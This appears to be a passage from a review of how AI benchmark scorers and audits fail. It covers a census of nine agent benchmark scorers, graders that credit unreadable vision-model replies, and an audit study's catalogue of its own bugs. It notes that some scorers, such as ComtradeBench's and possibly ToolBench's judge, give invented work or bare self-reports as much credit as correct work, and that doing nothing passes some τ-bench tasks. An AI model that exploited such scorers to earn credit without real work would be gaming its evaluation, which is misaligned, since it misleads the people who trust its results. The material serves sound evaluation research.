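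The software around the models handled errors, duplicates and submission, so seven models submitted identical files, and repairing the scorer would not have separated them. Their scores spread across the full range from 0 to 1 only when the researchers let the models make those decisions and also compared the records with the truth. A scorer probe tests outcome validity, so it can't show whether the agent or the surrounding software did the work.

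Zhang and colleagues then classified the scorers of nine benchmarks. They ran four of the scorers and only read the code of the other five. The benchmarks include the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models write correct calls to software functions, and ToolBench, which tests the use of online tools.

| Benchmark | What the scorer mainly checks | Can invented work score as high as correct work? | Evidence |
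|---|---|---|---|
| ComtradeBench | Form and self-report | Yes | Ran the scorer |
| τ-bench | Final database state | No | Ran the scorer |
| BFCL | Match with a specified call | No | Ran the scorer |
| GAIA | Final answer | No | Ran the scorer |
| SWE-bench | Program tests | No | Read the code |
| WebArena | Outcome, with a judge for some tasks | Mostly no | Read the code |
| AgentBench | Mostly outcomes | Mostly no | Read the code |
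| OSWorld | Final state | Partly | Read the code |
| ToolBench | A judge's opinion | Yes | Read the code |

Of the nine benchmarks, only ComtradeBench had a scorer that checked form or self-report alone, and the researchers already knew about that case. ToolBench could go wrong in a similar way, because its judge has no answer key and might pass a made-up answer that sounds confident. Zhang and colleagues did not run that judge, so their census does not show how often this happens.

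Even the four scorers that the researchers ran received very different amounts of testing. BFCL's scorer gave the expected verdict on all 2,000 prepared submissions. GAIA's was tested on only 15 answers. It accepted five correct answers and five in varied formats, and rejected five made-up ones. For τ-bench, the researchers replayed a successful run, then changed a database entry in one version and a required answer in another. The scorer rejected both.

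A "no" in the third column is also a narrow finding. SWE-bench received a "no" even though its tests accept many faulty patches. In the τ-bench probe, doing nothing was enough to pass 5 of 115 retail tasks.

The published results are a "validity card" for each of three benchmarks, which marks each item "pass", "fail" or "not probed". "Not probed" is a useful option, and it would have suited some of the items on which Cybench earned points under ABC only because the reviewers knew of no flaws. The cards still depend on how each item is defined. For example, τ-bench passes the item on empty submissions because its scorer gives no credit for form alone, even though an agent that does nothing passes those five tasks.

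### Real outputs under different scoring rules

Prepared probes contain only the oddities their writer thought of. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, instead stored the real outputs of five vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and scored them under different rules. Because the outputs stayed the same, any change in the score had to come from the rule.

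Their clearest case is MMAD, a benchmark for industrial inspection. When its grader can't find an option letter in a reply, it chooses the option spelled most like the reply. Asked whether a part was defective, one model replied, "The object is a nail." The grader matched this to "Yes" and marked it correct.

On 1,670 questions, the model Pixtral scored 65.6% under that rule and 44.4% when unreadable replies counted as wrong. Llama 3.2 scored 74.1% and 52.2%. The other three models answered with readable letters, so the rule didn't change their scores. An auditor who tested the grader only on well-formatted answers would have missed a fault that added more than 20 points to two models' scores.

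Counting unreadable replies as wrong also misgrades some of them. People read 110 of these replies without seeing the correct answers or the graders' verdicts. The models had chosen an option in only 23%, yet the spelling rule passed 72%. The stricter rule failed the 17% that stated the correct answer in words.

The grader for PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark, applied a similar spelling rule to every reply, including those it had already parsed correctly, which lowered Llama's overall score by 19 points. ScienceQA's grader accepted "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B).", and accepting both forms raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3%. A probe set with correct answers in varied forms would probably have caught this fault.

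These were fairly small models, and stronger ones usually follow formats better, but that doesn't remove every problem. Some versions of MMAD's released code keep the first letter they find in a reply, and others keep the last. A reasoning model that always gave a readable answer scored 68.9% with the first letter and 78.4% with the last, because it repeated the options before answering. Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing scores under at least two rules, along with how often the grader fell back on a guess or a default. They also want developers to state which part of a reply the grader uses.

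### Bugs in the audit

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found a series of faults in their own audit of five safety benchmarks. They had edited test items and measured how much the scores changed. Edits to format or wording should change little, while edits to the property being tested, such as making a toxic statement harmless, should usually change a lot. They summarised each result as a ratio:

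ratio = average change after property edits / larger of the average changes after format edits and wording edits.

To avoid dividing by zero, they never let the denominator fall below 0.01. A high ratio appears to show that scores depend on meaning more than presentation. Li and colleagues describe five ways in which such an audit can fail:

| Failure | How it misleads | What happened in their audit |
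|---|---|---|
| Silent no-op | An edit never reaches the text that the scorer reads, so the score looks stable | Format edits did not reach the new scorer on two benchmarks |
| Extraction artefact | The result depends on whether a text pattern can find the answer | The pattern could read only 44% of one model's answers |
| Unfaithful scoring | The scorer departs from the benchmark's intended method | A 99% score on a bias test looked like fairness but meant a preference for stereotypes |
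| Broken pairing | The error calculation treats an item and its edited version as unrelated | A ratio of about 9.5 had an interval 26.4 wide |
| Wrong interpretation | The ratio penalises a benchmark on which a good model's answers should stay the same | No change on a bias test could have meant a fair model or a broken test |

While repairing a silent no-op, the researchers introduced a case of unfaithful scoring in ToxiGen, in which a model labels statements as toxic or not. The new code compared the probabilities the model gave the two labels, but requested only the model's 50 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). On most items, neither label was among the 50, so the code treated both as impossible and chose the more common class.

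Format and wording edits therefore changed nothing, and both averages were exactly 0. Property edits changed the correct label while the verdict stayed the same, which produced an average change of 0.2. With the floor of 0.01, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20. On most items, the model's answer had played no part in this seemingly excellent result. Li and colleagues noticed the problem only when they inspected the underlying probabilities. After the repair, the ratios for their two models were about 8 and 11.

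Broken pairing can hide a real effect. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 items correctly, and editing the items turns four correct answers into wrong ones. The score falls by 2 percentage points. If the auditor compares each item with its own edited version, the standard error of that fall is about 1 point. Treating the two sets as unrelated raises it to about 4, which is too large to distinguish the fall from chance. The same mistake could hide a difference between two scoring rules applied to the same outputs.

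When Li and colleagues repaired their audit, seven of its ten results changed verdict. This shows that such bugs can matter, but not how common they are. The study covered two models and five benchmarks, with 200 items per model-benchmark pair and a single prompt template. The five failures are ones the team happened to find in its own code, and it says the list is incomplete. None of the ten results could have met the team's standard for a confirmed finding, because the team had not yet implemented two of the standard's six conditions.

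They ask auditors to publish a record of every bug, including the false number a reader would have seen and how much the fix changed it. That record would help readers judge an audit, but it can't include bugs nobody noticed. An auditor can catch some of those with controls. Before relying on the nine replies in the library example, the auditor should run the audit on a grader that passes everything and on one that fails everything, and confirm that it reports a failure for each. If it reports that either grader is sound, the replies or the verdicts are probably getting lost somewhere between the grader and the report.

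Auditors could also plant faults in sound graders. Li and colleagues object that this requires knowing which faults to plant, which does limit the method. But it would give auditors a known total for calculating recall, which BenchGuard's 12 defects lack. If auditors planted 50 reversed ranges and missing minus signs and a tool found 40, its recall for those two kinds of fault would be 80%.
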